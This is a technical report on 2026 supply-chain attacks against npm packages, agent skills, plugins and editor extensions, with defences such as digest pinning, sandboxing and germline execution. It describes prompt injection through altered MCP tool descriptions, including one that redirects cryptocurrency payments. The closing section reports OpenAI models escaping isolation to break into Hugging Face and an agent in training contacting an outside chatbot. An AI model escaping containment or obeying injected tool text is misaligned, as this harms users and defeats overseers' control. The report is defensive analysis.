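A day earlier, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, which anyone can do. One of the project's workflows automatically ran code from outside proposals with the project's permissions. The attacker's code used those permissions to alter a cache that the release workflow also used. When maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code. That code obtained the workflow's short-lived identity token and used it to publish to npm.

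The attestations on the malicious packages named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and nobody could have distinguished them from the attestations on legitimate releases. The attacker did not need to steal an npm password, take over a maintainer's account or edit the release workflow. Unit 42 calls the TanStack packages the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. Red Hat's packages followed later that month in the Miasma attack.

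TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders. *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that a monitoring service run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the new releases. Detection took roughly 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarizes the project's own investigation. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests in the release workflow.

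The malware spread within twenty minutes. When someone installed an affected package, it collected their credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages they maintained. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a breach of the company's GitHub environment in which the attacker did not reach customers' production systems.

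TanStack then changed its workflows, as Masiero describes in *After cyberattacks*. It removed the trigger that had given outside proposals the project's permissions, turned off its build caches and pinned the outside components of its workflows to exact versions. It also planned to scan every proposed change for unsafe workflow settings and to let only core maintainers edit the workflows. The project considered accepting proposals by invitation only, but some feared that this would drive people away, since maintainers often start by proposing a change.

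### Was SLSA Level 3 defeated?

Several reports said the malicious packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", which would mean the attacker had defeated the protections of the standard's highest build level. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the attestations were not Level 3. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, which does not require isolated builds.

SLSA's position is correct because a level describes how the build platform works, and a platform with poor isolation can still produce a valid signature. The mistake was easy to make because a valid signature doesn't show the level, so users have to know what the platform guarantees.

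SLSA also claimed that Level 3 isolation would have stopped this attack. The attacker had to corrupt a cache and reach the signing credentials from inside a build, and Level 3 prohibits both. The claim is correct, but nearly by definition, because a platform that allowed the attack would not qualify as Level 3, even if its operator said it did. Users still need evidence that a particular platform provides the isolation.

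Level 3 would not have prevented the first step either. The SLSA project acknowledges that the unsafe workflow trigger is outside its scope and that attackers have used the same weakness in other ways, such as to steal publishing credentials. An attacker with a stolen credential could publish a package without provenance, as happened with axios, and only users who required provenance would be protected.

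SLSA conceded that the malicious packages would have passed a check for the expected builder, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the usual ones. Most verification policies rely on these values. Users could have required a Level 3 builder, but that policy would also have rejected TanStack's genuine releases, which came from the same Level 2 workflow. Stricter checks by users could not have solved the problem until TanStack changed how it built its packages.

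### Signing certificates at OpenAI

The TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took "limited credential material" from internal source repositories that the employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials, reached user data or altered its software. It published this statement only two days after the attack, while a forensics firm was helping it investigate.

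Those repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, including those for macOS, Windows and iOS. OpenAI found no malware signed with them, but it replaced them as a precaution. An attacker who obtained the macOS certificate could have put a valid signature on a fake ChatGPT or Codex app.

OpenAI did not revoke the old macOS certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. It gave users until June 12 to update. In the meantime, it worked to block notarization of any new software under the old certificate, so that macOS would by default refuse a fake app even if its signature was valid. Because Apple separates signing from notarization, one check still worked when the other was in doubt.

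After the axios attack, OpenAI had started configuring its employees' machines to refuse very new packages, but the two affected computers did not have the setting yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download, which is plausible given how quickly outsiders identified the malware.

### ChainDrop and harmful source code

At TanStack, the source code was clean and the attacker corrupted the build. With ChainDrop, a worm that appeared on August 4, 2026, the malware was already in the source code, and the normal build packaged it.

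The first target was keyv, a library for storing data, whose maintainer also publishes the cacheable family of packages. The attacker appears to have taken over the maintainer's account. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The earliest malicious change dates from 09:02 UTC, and at 09:08 a comment from the same account warned people not to merge or publish anything until someone had investigated. The malicious code still reached the main branch, with no record of anyone merging it through the usual proposal process. At 09:35, the project's own workflow published keyv 6.0.0 to npm with genuine provenance.

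Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) identified 11 malicious releases from this maintainer's projects, the last at 10:28. Snyk found that keyv 6.0.0 differed from the preceding test version in only three files. The library's working code was identical, so it still behaved normally and users had no reason to suspect anything.

Someone who followed keyv's provenance to the source could have found the malware there, and an independent rebuild would have reproduced the malware. TanStack's attestations pointed to harmless code, so rebuilding its packages from the named source would have produced clean files that differed from the published ones.

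The attacker also added startup hooks for Claude Code and VS Code to the keyv repository, much as Miasma had done elsewhere. GitHub marked that change as "verified". Snyk points out that the mark proved only that GitHub had signed the change, not that the maintainer had authorized it.

After the first 11 releases, ChainDrop spread mostly by finding npm tokens on infected machines and using them to publish directly, without provenance. For any package that normally had provenance, its absence could have served as a warning, as with axios. The worm also contained code for publishing one specific project's package with genuine provenance, but Unit 42 never saw that code run.

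According to Harness' *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026), SafeDep confirmed 2,234 malicious versions under 444 package names, and the worm reached 12 organizations in less than four hours. The install figure in Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) overstates the likely damage, because many of the packages depend on each other, so a single installation can count several times, and because the malicious versions were available for much less than a month. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 environments, which is a minimum because no company can observe every victim.

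ChainDrop was still active in the autumn. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, reported a new infected package on October 9.

### What would have stopped each attack

The table assumes that the project had adopted each measure and that its users enforced it where necessary. The ChainDrop column covers only the first 11 releases.

| Measure | axios 1.14.1 | TanStack | ChainDrop |
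|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse weaker evidence of origin than before | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Require an isolated build (SLSA Level 3) | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Require attested two-person review of the source | Stops it | No effect | Probably stops it |
| Have a maintainer approve each release | Doubtful | Probably stops it | Doubtful |
| Wait a day before installing | Stops it | Stops it | Very likely stops it |
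| Alert on releases from failed builds | No effect | Earlier warning | No known effect |

#### Isolated builds

GitHub has made some of the necessary isolation automatic. Since June 2026, workflows triggered by outside proposals can no longer change the caches that more trusted workflows use, which closes the route from TanStack's unsafe workflow to its release workflow. That month GitHub (2026) also changed its standard component for fetching source code to block outsiders' code by default in the most commonly exploited kind of privileged workflow. Workflows can still fetch that code by other means, and some other triggers remain unprotected.

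Safer defaults will probably achieve more than further warnings. GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow for years before the TanStack attack, yet *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* found that it and a related trigger were tied for the most common root cause, with five cases.

#### Source attestations

Source attestations would have helped most with ChainDrop. If users' policies had required evidence of two-person review, the attacker would have needed a second person's approval for the change to keyv. The requirement would not have helped at TanStack, because the commit named in the attestations was genuine.

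Many small projects have only one maintainer and could not meet this requirement. A policy that refused all their packages would be hard to work under, but exempting them would let in many packages that don't meet the requirement.

#### Human approval of releases

In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, an optional setting that holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub, which runs npm, intends this to prevent automated workflows from publishing releases with their credentials alone. With this setting on, the identity token stolen at TanStack could have submitted the malicious versions but not released them. The maintainers would probably have investigated if two new versions of each of 42 packages were waiting for approval. But a maintainer who approves releases every day might still accept a single malicious one out of habit.

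Staged publishing is weaker if the attacker controls the maintainer's computer. The axios maintainer used two-factor authentication, and the attacker published anyway. A proposal in Adventures in Nodeland, a programming newsletter, would require a second maintainer to approve each release of the most-downloaded 0.1% of packages. That would have made the axios attack much harder, but it does not suit projects with one maintainer.

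Another of npm's changes might have stopped the axios attack without requiring a second maintainer. Since June, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The email address on the axios maintainer's account had changed to the attacker's by the time version 1.14.1 appeared. An attacker who knows about the delay could leave the address unchanged.

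#### Alerts on failed builds

SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. Both runs that published the malicious TanStack packages failed, so an alert would have worked, although standard tools for checking provenance don't look at how a run ended. SLSA estimates that an alert could have reduced users' exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since outsiders noticed the packages within about 20 minutes, but TanStack would have heard sooner. The alert takes little effort and is worth having, but an attacker can avoid it by not breaking the tests.

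#### Waiting periods

Waiting before installing a new version is the only measure in the table that would probably have protected users from all three attacks. By default, pnpm now refuses to install any version less than a day old, though users can lengthen the wait or turn it off, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. pnpm's reason for the delay is that people usually detect malware quickly. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days before suggesting a new version.

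Malware can be discovered even if all users wait before installing a new release. In the TanStack case, the first alert came from a service that monitors new releases, and Snyk's researchers examined the keyv packages without installing them. Such detection works less well against malware that shows little activity or hides its purpose. The xz backdoor was discovered more than a month after the first release that contained it, so waiting a day or even a week would have made no difference.

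Delay also leaves users exposed when a new version fixes a serious security flaw. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, and pnpm lets users exempt particular packages from the delay. Someone who makes such an exception installs, in a hurry, a release that few people have examined.

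## How was approved code replaced by other code?

Attackers and researchers replaced approved code by exploiting checks on something other than the code itself, such as a repository's name, an old scan result or the version an agent had requested. At TanStack and keyv, the harmful code came from each project's own release system. In these cases, the version that reviewers had approved was fine, but users could receive a different one.

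AIR, Bloom Security and Orca Security reported most of these failures, and all three sell defences against them. Their figures are mostly counts of users at risk, who may far outnumber those who were harmed.

### Names that can change hands

A skill marketplace often stores only a listing, and the user's installer fetches the skill from a GitHub repository. The marketplace has in effect approved the repository's address, and whoever controls the repository decides what users install.

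AIR, the company that planted a harmless skill on a marketplace in June 2026, calls the takeover of such repositories SkillJacking. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, 925 skills already in use "were hijacked" this way, affecting 134,000 agents. It is safer to read these figures as counts of skills that someone could have taken over and agents that used them, rather than of completed attacks. AIR uses similarly strong wording for its own planted skill, writing that it "seized control" of 26,000 agents when the skill only collected email addresses.

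A file's address doesn't show who controls the file. Pinning to the reviewed version would keep a new owner's changes from reaching existing users, and AIR describes pinning as the industry's answer to this kind of substitution.

npm's trusted publishing had a related flaw, which Bloom Security named SlugFest. Adebayo reports that npm recognized a maintainer's registered repository by its name when it should have used the permanent ID that GitHub gives each repository. A name can come to refer to a different repository, for instance if an owner gives up an account name and someone else registers it. An attacker who held the right name could publish a package without stealing any credentials.

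Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with more than 10 million combined downloads. That averages roughly 6,700 per package, so most were probably little used. The axios package alone gets ten times the combined total in a week. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. Agents evidently do choose such packages, but this one may not have contained anything harmful.

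Users' own checks could have failed in the same way. A verification policy that identified the expected repository only by its address would have accepted provenance from an impostor's repository at that address. Checking the permanent ID instead prevents this, but the ID stays the same when an intruder takes over the owner's account, as apparently happened to keyv's maintainer.

An installer on the user's machine can also replace approved code if it identifies skills only by name. Orca Security found that installing a skill from a prominent marketplace, which it does not identify, silently replaced any existing skill with the same name, even one from a different repository. In one test, Orca's skill overwrote a widely used skill maintained by the marketplace's operator. The installer should have compared the source repositories as well as the names. Orca recommends a warning whenever a new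 skill would replace one from another repository.

### Approvals that outlast the code

The same marketplace displayed clean audit results for skills that had changed since the audit. It scanned each skill when the skill first appeared, and again only after a certain number of installations. Between scans, which could be days or weeks apart, the owner could change the files and keep the clean result.

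Orca's researchers tried this with a skill of their own. After it passed the scan, they altered it, and real users installed the altered version while the marketplace still displayed the original scan result. The added code only sent each machine's network address and name to the researchers. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill. Orca says the skill was widely distributed but gives no total.

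The marketplace should have attached its audit result to a digest of the files it scanned, rather than to a listing, and shown the result only to users who would receive those exact files. The clean result would then have disappeared as soon as the files changed. Orca recommends continuous scanning, which would shorten the time between a change and the next scan, but a user could still install the changed skill in that time.

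The marketplace's update command could also replace approved code. It updated every installed skill at once, and users could neither review the changes first nor keep a particular version. A skill that was harmless when installed could therefore become malicious at the next update, even if the user had read all of its original code. Orca advises marketplaces to let users update skills one at a time and see what has changed.

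The security company Invariant Labs found that an MCP server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a new description can carry a prompt injection from a source the user already trusts. The finding does not establish how many servers have done this.

A harness that stores only the tool's name will not detect such a change. It could store a digest of the full description, compare it with a digest of the description the server sends at each connection, and ask the user for approval again if they differ. Codex already does this for hooks. The digest would not reveal a change in the tool's code if the description stayed the same.

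### A pin that four agents did not check

Pinning should solve most of these problems. Plugin marketplaces can pin a plugin to a Git commit by its 40-character digest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line agent describes a plugin pinned this way as immune to later changes in the repository.

On September 17, 2026, AIR reported that this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could deliver different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

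An agent should install a plugin only if the commit that ends up on the user's machine matches the pinned commit. The four agents made sure that they requested the pinned commit, but they didn't compare it with the one they received. Constantin (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that this comparison takes one line of code.

An attacker first needed control of the repository behind a plugin that the victim used. Digital Matters says this could happen through a dishonest author, a maintainer's stolen account or a repository that has changed owners. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to do anything more. It also says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. That figure presumably covers users of all four products, whether or not an attacker controlled any of their plugins.

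Red Hat found unpinned plugins in Claude Code's marketplace. The owner of an unpinned plugin can already change its code at will, so Plugin4Shell mattered most to organizations that had reviewed a plugin, pinned the reviewed commit and relied on the pin.

AIR told the four vendors in June. The table shows the position when Digital Matters checked on September 27.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 |
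| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product for most users |

Some users may not know that they need the update. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but omit the new check, whereas OpenAI's notes mention it. Digital Matters also cites a report that the flaw had no CVE number by September 18, so companies that use the public CVE list to find outdated software could easily have missed it. For people whose agent has no fix, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and finding out which repositories the pins refer to.

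A marketplace could not solve this alone. Even if it reviewed the right commit and recorded the right pin, the failure came later, when the agent fetched the files. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosting sites that block one form of the attack, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other sites the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw took a different form.

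A marketplace could go further and serve its own stored copies of the plugins it has reviewed, so that the repository's owner could not change what users receive. AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filtering product, says that customers who used them were not affected. But an agent that downloads a stored copy still has to compare it with the approved version, in case somebody has replaced the copy. Six weeks after AIR's announcement, an attacker replaced stored copies in Cursor's extension marketplace.

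### A backdoored extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's editor can use many VS Code extensions. Most come from Open VSX, an open registry, but users download them through Cursor's own marketplace. According to Cursor's help page *Extensions*, Cursor scans each extension for malware before offering it.

On October 29, 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly in the cache that marketplace serves its files from. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the altered copies were available for about 11 hours under the version numbers 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor has a reason to prefer a low estimate because its own systems failed.

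Anthropic had not published the altered copies, and they were never on Open VSX. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that an Anthropic staff member said the versions in Anthropic's official channels were fine. A user who checked Anthropic's source code or releases would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker had started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside company that provided AI training and inference. The key gave access to stored records of coding agents' sessions, and a few of those records still contained customers' credentials. The attacker used these credentials to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, and eventually found another credential that allowed changes to the cache.

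The altered extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the user's computer. Cursor's *Security notice* says this step would nearly always have failed, because the malware contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The malware still sent details of the computer to the attacker and installed programs that kept running after the user removed the extension.

#### Was there a signature check?

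In August 2026, Cursor's help page listed signature verification for extensions as optional. Administrators of enterprise teams could require a valid Open VSX signature before their developers installed an extension.

Bug reports from early 2026 show that Cursor's installer sometimes tried to check signatures even when users mentioned no such team policy. *Ms-toolsai.jupyter extension fails to install via CLI/UI* describes an installation that failed because the signature file was damaged. *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers* traces another failure to a build of Cursor that lacked the program for checking signatures. An installer that rejects a damaged signature may still accept an unsigned file or one signed by the wrong party, so it is unclear whether the users who received the altered Claude Code extension had any working check.

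Strict verification should have stopped the attack, because Open VSX had never received the altered files and so could not have signed them. In the first bug report, the signature file came from the same marketplace server as the extension. That is safe only if the editor gets Open VSX's public key from somewhere else. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server could supply their own key and a signature that matches it.

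Microsoft's own marketplace for VS Code takes the stricter approach of signing every extension when the developer publishes it. By default, the editor verifies that signature at installation, according to Microsoft (2025). This check would catch a file that someone replaced in a cache, but not malware published through the developer's own account.

Cursor also scanned for malware, but the scan probably took place before files reached the cache, so it would not have examined the altered copies. Administrators could make users wait a set number of hours after a version's release, but the default was zero. Even a wait might have failed here, because if it is counted from the genuine version's release, a file swapped in later is treated as equally old. Waiting a day protected users in the npm attacks because each malicious package had a new version number.

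Cursor removed the altered copies, took the marketplace offline and replaced its credentials. It rebuilt the marketplace after checking that every other extension was authentic. It last saw the attacker on November 1 and blocked that attempt. The new credentials shut out this attacker, and a signature check in every user's editor would also limit what someone could do with a credential stolen later.

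### Exact files and a permanent identity

The common rule is to tie an approval to a digest of the exact files and to the permanent identity of whoever may change them, then check both again just before the code runs. The table shows how much each part of the approval would have helped if the user's machine had enforced it.

| Case | Digest of the approved files or text | Permanent identity |
|---|---|---|
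| SkillJacking | Blocks changes to an approved skill | Depends on how the intruder took over the repository |
| SlugFest | Protects users who stay on an approved version | Blocks the impostor |
| Skill changed after its audit | Blocks the change | No effect |
| Skill with another skill's name | Blocks the replacement | Blocks the replacement |
| Changed tool description | Blocks the new text, but not new behaviour | No effect |
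| Plugin4Shell | Blocks the substitution | No effect |
| Cursor's marketplace | Blocks the altered copy | Blocks it, if Open VSX must be the signer |

The digest provides more of the protection, but it cannot identify a good update, because nobody can approve a version that does not exist yet. When a new version arrives, the user can check the permanent identity to see whether it comes from the same publisher as the last one, and someone can then review the new files and record their digest. The identity does not protect against the rightful owner, who could have carried out the Plugin4Shell attack from the genuine repository.

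The approved digest also has to come from somewhere other than the server that delivers the files. Otherwise an intruder like the one in Cursor's cache could replace both.

#### Checking again before the code runs

Security engineers call the time between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The audited skills in Orca's tests had a gap of days or weeks. A harness that compares the digest only at installation leaves a smaller gap, during which another program could change the files on the user's disk before the agent loads them. The harness can narrow the gap further by keeping approved files where ordinary programs cannot write and comparing the digest each time it loads them.

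Computing the digest of a typical skill takes well under a second, and Google's Borg performs a comparable check whenever someone asks it to start a program. Most of the work is in reviewing changes. If a developer uses 30 skills and each changes once a month, a rule that requires approval for every change produces about one request a day, which adds to approval fatigue. A company can reduce this work by having one reviewer examine each update and distribute the new digest to everyone, but a mistake by that reviewer would then affect everyone.

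Even a check at the moment of execution covers only the files in the digest. It would not have stopped the attack that Mozilla's 0DIN programme demonstrated, in which an unchanged repository fetched harmful code during setup.

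## What limits the harm when signed code is malicious?

If approved code is malicious, the harm depends on what the code can reach and what data it receives. Sandboxes, network rules and short-lived credentials limit what it can reach, whether or not it has a valid signature. Limiting the data is harder because a tool needs some of the user's data to do its job.

### A leak through a permitted connection

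Aun and colleagues built signed tools that leaked data while also doing the work they advertised. In one test, an agent used a text-recognition tool during a session that involved personnel, board, financial and public documents. The security policy let the tool contact one outside service, which was entitled to see the financial documents but not the personnel or board ones. MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts what tools can do, enforced the policy and, at its strongest setting, blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address. The tool still leaked confidential documents in every trial by putting them in its requests to the permitted service. That service had no right to see them, and an attacker may control a service that the user has approved.

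The researchers also had a language model write hidden code for a note-reading tool, which produced 91 working variants. Limiting where data could be sent stopped all 71 variants that sent it to an unlisted address and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The overall rate of 78% is a poor guide to how many real attacks the limits would stop, because the mix of variants reflects what the researchers asked the model to write.

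Inspecting the tools in advance would not have been a reliable alternative. Aun and colleagues wrote another 52 malicious releases by hand. A code scan flagged only one release after the researchers had disguised the code, and a short trial run with decoy data flagged 28.

### Limits on what a tool can reach

An ordinary sandbox, such as a ToolHive container, keeps a tool away from files and credentials elsewhere on the machine, but a sandbox can have gaps. MCP Armor, a program that puts tools in a sandbox, comes with a list of its own. It cannot contain a remote server, and on Linux it limits connections by port number instead of host name. Nearly all encrypted websites use the same port, so a tool allowed to contact one can contact the others too.

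#### AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits what each MCP server can access, much as Android does for apps. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific resources, such as one folder or one web address, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks access to everything else. The server needs no changes.

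The researchers had language models generate these permission lists for 296 popular servers, then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. They report that 80.9% of the lists were correct, but most developers never replied, so that figure is based on only 21 definite answers, 17 of them favourable. The researchers also wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the generated list was identical for 28 of them. Most of the differences were permissions that the models had left out, which would break a feature but not expose any data.

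Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight of them and some of the attacks from a ninth, which combined several. For example, it stopped a maps server from contacting an unlisted address. It did not stop a clock server whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool, because AgentBound's limits permitted every action involved. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

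#### MCPGuard-Dynamic

Meta's program enforces its rules from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The rules limit which files a tool may open, which programs it may run and which destinations it may contact. In Aun and colleagues' tests, sending data directly to an unlisted address worked in all three configurations without the kernel component and in none of the four with it.

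The leak through the permitted service worked in all seven configurations. One configuration reapplied the rules for each call, but this didn't help because the tool's memory persisted between calls. Aun and colleagues see the leak as a limit of the approach rather than a bug, since MCPGuard-Dynamic controls where a tool may send data but not which data it sends.

#### Short-lived credentials

Two papers describe ways to provide the narrow, short-lived access that NVIDIA's testers suggest. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed list of permissions granted for a limited time. *MCPGuard* (2025), a paper about an unrelated scanner with a similar name, describes a framework that issues narrow credentials only when a tool needs them.

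Token expiry helps less against an automated attack, since the TanStack attacker needed a stolen token for only a few minutes. It also doesn't protect documents that the user gives the tool for its work.

| Control | What it restricts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sandbox | The files and network addresses a program can reach | Misuse of anything inside the sandbox; escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
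| AgentBound | Each server's access to files, settings and web addresses | Leaks to a permitted address; harmful use of a permitted action |
| MCPGuard-Dynamic | Files, programs and destinations, with enforcement in the kernel | Leaks to a permitted destination |
| Short-lived credentials | What a stolen credential can open, and for how long | Misuse before expiry; leaks of data the tool already has |

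### Giving each copy only what its destination may see

Aun and colleagues' own defence, germline execution, instead limits the data that malicious code can reach. Every call runs in throwaway copies of the tool, which start from a process that has never held user data. The name comes from biology, where changes a body acquires during its life do not pass back into the germline, the cells that produce the next generation.

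Suppose an agent gives a text-recognition tool an invoice and a salary sheet. The agent is allowed to see both, but the outside service the tool uses is allowed to see only the invoice.

1. At installation, the agent's platform verifies the tool's signature and starts the tool in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the code but never receives user data. Before it starts each copy, a trusted program called the broker checks for channels through which data could have entered, and refuses the tool if it finds one.
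2. The broker reads the documents' labels, but not their contents, and groups the possible recipients by what each may see. The recipients are the agent and every service that the tool's signed manifest declares. This call needs two copies, one for the service and one for the agent.
3. The first copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. It has no network connection, so it passes its request to the broker. The broker sends the request to the service, records the reply and returns it to the copy.
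4. The broker destroys the first copy, along with any programs it started.
5. The second copy receives both documents and prepares the answer for the agent. If it tries to contact the service, the broker does not deliver the request. When the request matches the one from the first copy, the second copy gets the recorded reply. Otherwise it gets a blank, and the broker logs the mismatch.
6. The broker labels the answer according to everything that went into it, gives it to the agent and destroys the second copy.

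Hidden code can still run in both copies, but in the first it has no salary data to add to the request, and in the second its request never leaves the machine. A tool that must keep data between calls, such as a login session, stores it with the broker, which has separate storage for each level of access.

The broker starts a copy for every declared service, even one that the tool may not contact. Aun and colleagues also tried starting copies only on demand. A document that a service was not allowed to see could then affect whether the service received a request, and a test tool revealed a 64-bit secret this way, one bit per call. Nothing leaked when the broker started every copy.

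### The noninterference guarantee

The researchers prove that what a service receives cannot depend on documents it may not see, a property called noninterference. Let ℓ(x) be the set of labels on document x, and c(d) the set of labels that destination d may see. Document x may go to d only if ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d). The requests that d receives are then

requests(d) = F(m, X(d), σ(d), τ, R(d)).

- F is whatever the tool's code computes, whether harmless or malicious.
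- m is the public information about the call, such as the documents' names.
- X(d) is the contents of the documents that d may see.
- σ(d) is the stored data available to the copy that serves d.
- τ is a clock setting and a random seed, which the broker chooses without reading any document.
- R(d) is the replies that this copy may receive.

The formula doesn't use the salary sheet's contents. If somebody doubled every salary and changed nothing else, the text-recognition service would receive the same requests. For a tool with its own source of randomness, the probabilities of the possible requests would stay the same.

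The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, leaving aside what the timing of its requests may reveal.
- The germline process has never held user data.
- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the policy on who may see what are all correct.
- The call's arguments and the documents' names and labels are not secret.
- The broker treats a service's reply as if it contained everything that the service may see.

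None of these assumptions requires the tool to be trustworthy, so the guarantee holds even if every reviewer missed the hidden code. But whoever sets the labels must set them correctly. If a personnel file lacks its label, the tool can send it to services that should not have it. The assumption about arguments may also be hard to satisfy with an AI agent, because the model writes the arguments. If the model typed a salary into an argument instead of passing the salary sheet as a labelled document, the guarantee would not cover that salary.

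### Results and costs

Aun and colleagues ran 51 attack cases three times under each of six arrangements. They planted random markers in the protected documents and counted a leak when a marker reached a recipient not allowed to see it.

| Arrangement | Attack runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected publisher | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
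| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with only one copy per call | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 of 153 |

Labels on replies barely helped, because they control what the agent does with a reply, not what the tool itself sends out. Labels can also be wrong if a reply contains data from an earlier call, which is a weakness for systems that rely on them, such as CaMeL and FIDES. Limits on files and destinations stopped about half of the remaining leaks, and a fresh process for each call stopped most of the rest. Only separate copies for different recipients eliminated the last leaks.

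The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so a result of zero in their own tests would be weak evidence without the proof. But the proof covers the design, and the tests can confirm only part of the prototype's behaviour. The direct comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic is small, with one fully matched attack and three trials.

Germline execution usually stops leaks without revealing that the tool is malicious. The broker logged a mismatch in only 12 cases during the attack runs, and in none of the harmless runs. When a mismatch occurs, investigators can rerun the signed release to check whether the forbidden document caused it. If it did, a registry would have good grounds for removing the tool. Without a mismatch, a user may keep using a malicious tool indefinitely, with the leak blocked each time.

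A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for every call. Each additional copy added about 56 milliseconds. In the researchers' ordinary session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, but a company with more complicated access rules would probably need more copies. The researchers also made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code. Every result matched the unprotected servers' results except for the time of day. The typical delay rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a language model's response time.

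### What germline execution does not stop

Aun and colleagues designed the system to prevent leaks, not other damage. A malicious tool could still send a permitted service a command to delete a customer's records, because the command need not contain a secret. To prevent this, a harness would need separate controls on actions, such as a person's approval. The prototype's copies cannot write to the user's files, which protects the files but makes the prototype a poor fit for tools that edit code.

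Timing channels are also out of scope. A copy that holds a secret could slow the machine down in a pattern that another copy detects. Running the copies one after another reduced the channel the researchers measured from at least 38 bits per second to at most 0.61, but did not close it.

The broker cannot copy a remote MCP server, so it treats every reply as containing everything the server may see. In one test, this stopped a leak that ordinary labels had missed. But it also blocked three public posts based on replies from a harmless server, while ordinary labels blocked one.

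Germline execution can be combined with limits on destinations, although the researchers have not measured the combination. Other defences are still needed against prompt injection that involves no hidden code.

### What OpenAI does with its own agents

AI companies also run agents that can access valuable data and execute unreviewed code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets different rules for research, staff use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), covers the main points.

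During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole computing cluster. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

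Two incidents in 2026 led to these rules. In July, OpenAI's models got past their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, which many development environments need. On September 20, an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35-second limit starts only when someone orders a halt, so it would have saved little of that time if most of it was spent deciding what to do.

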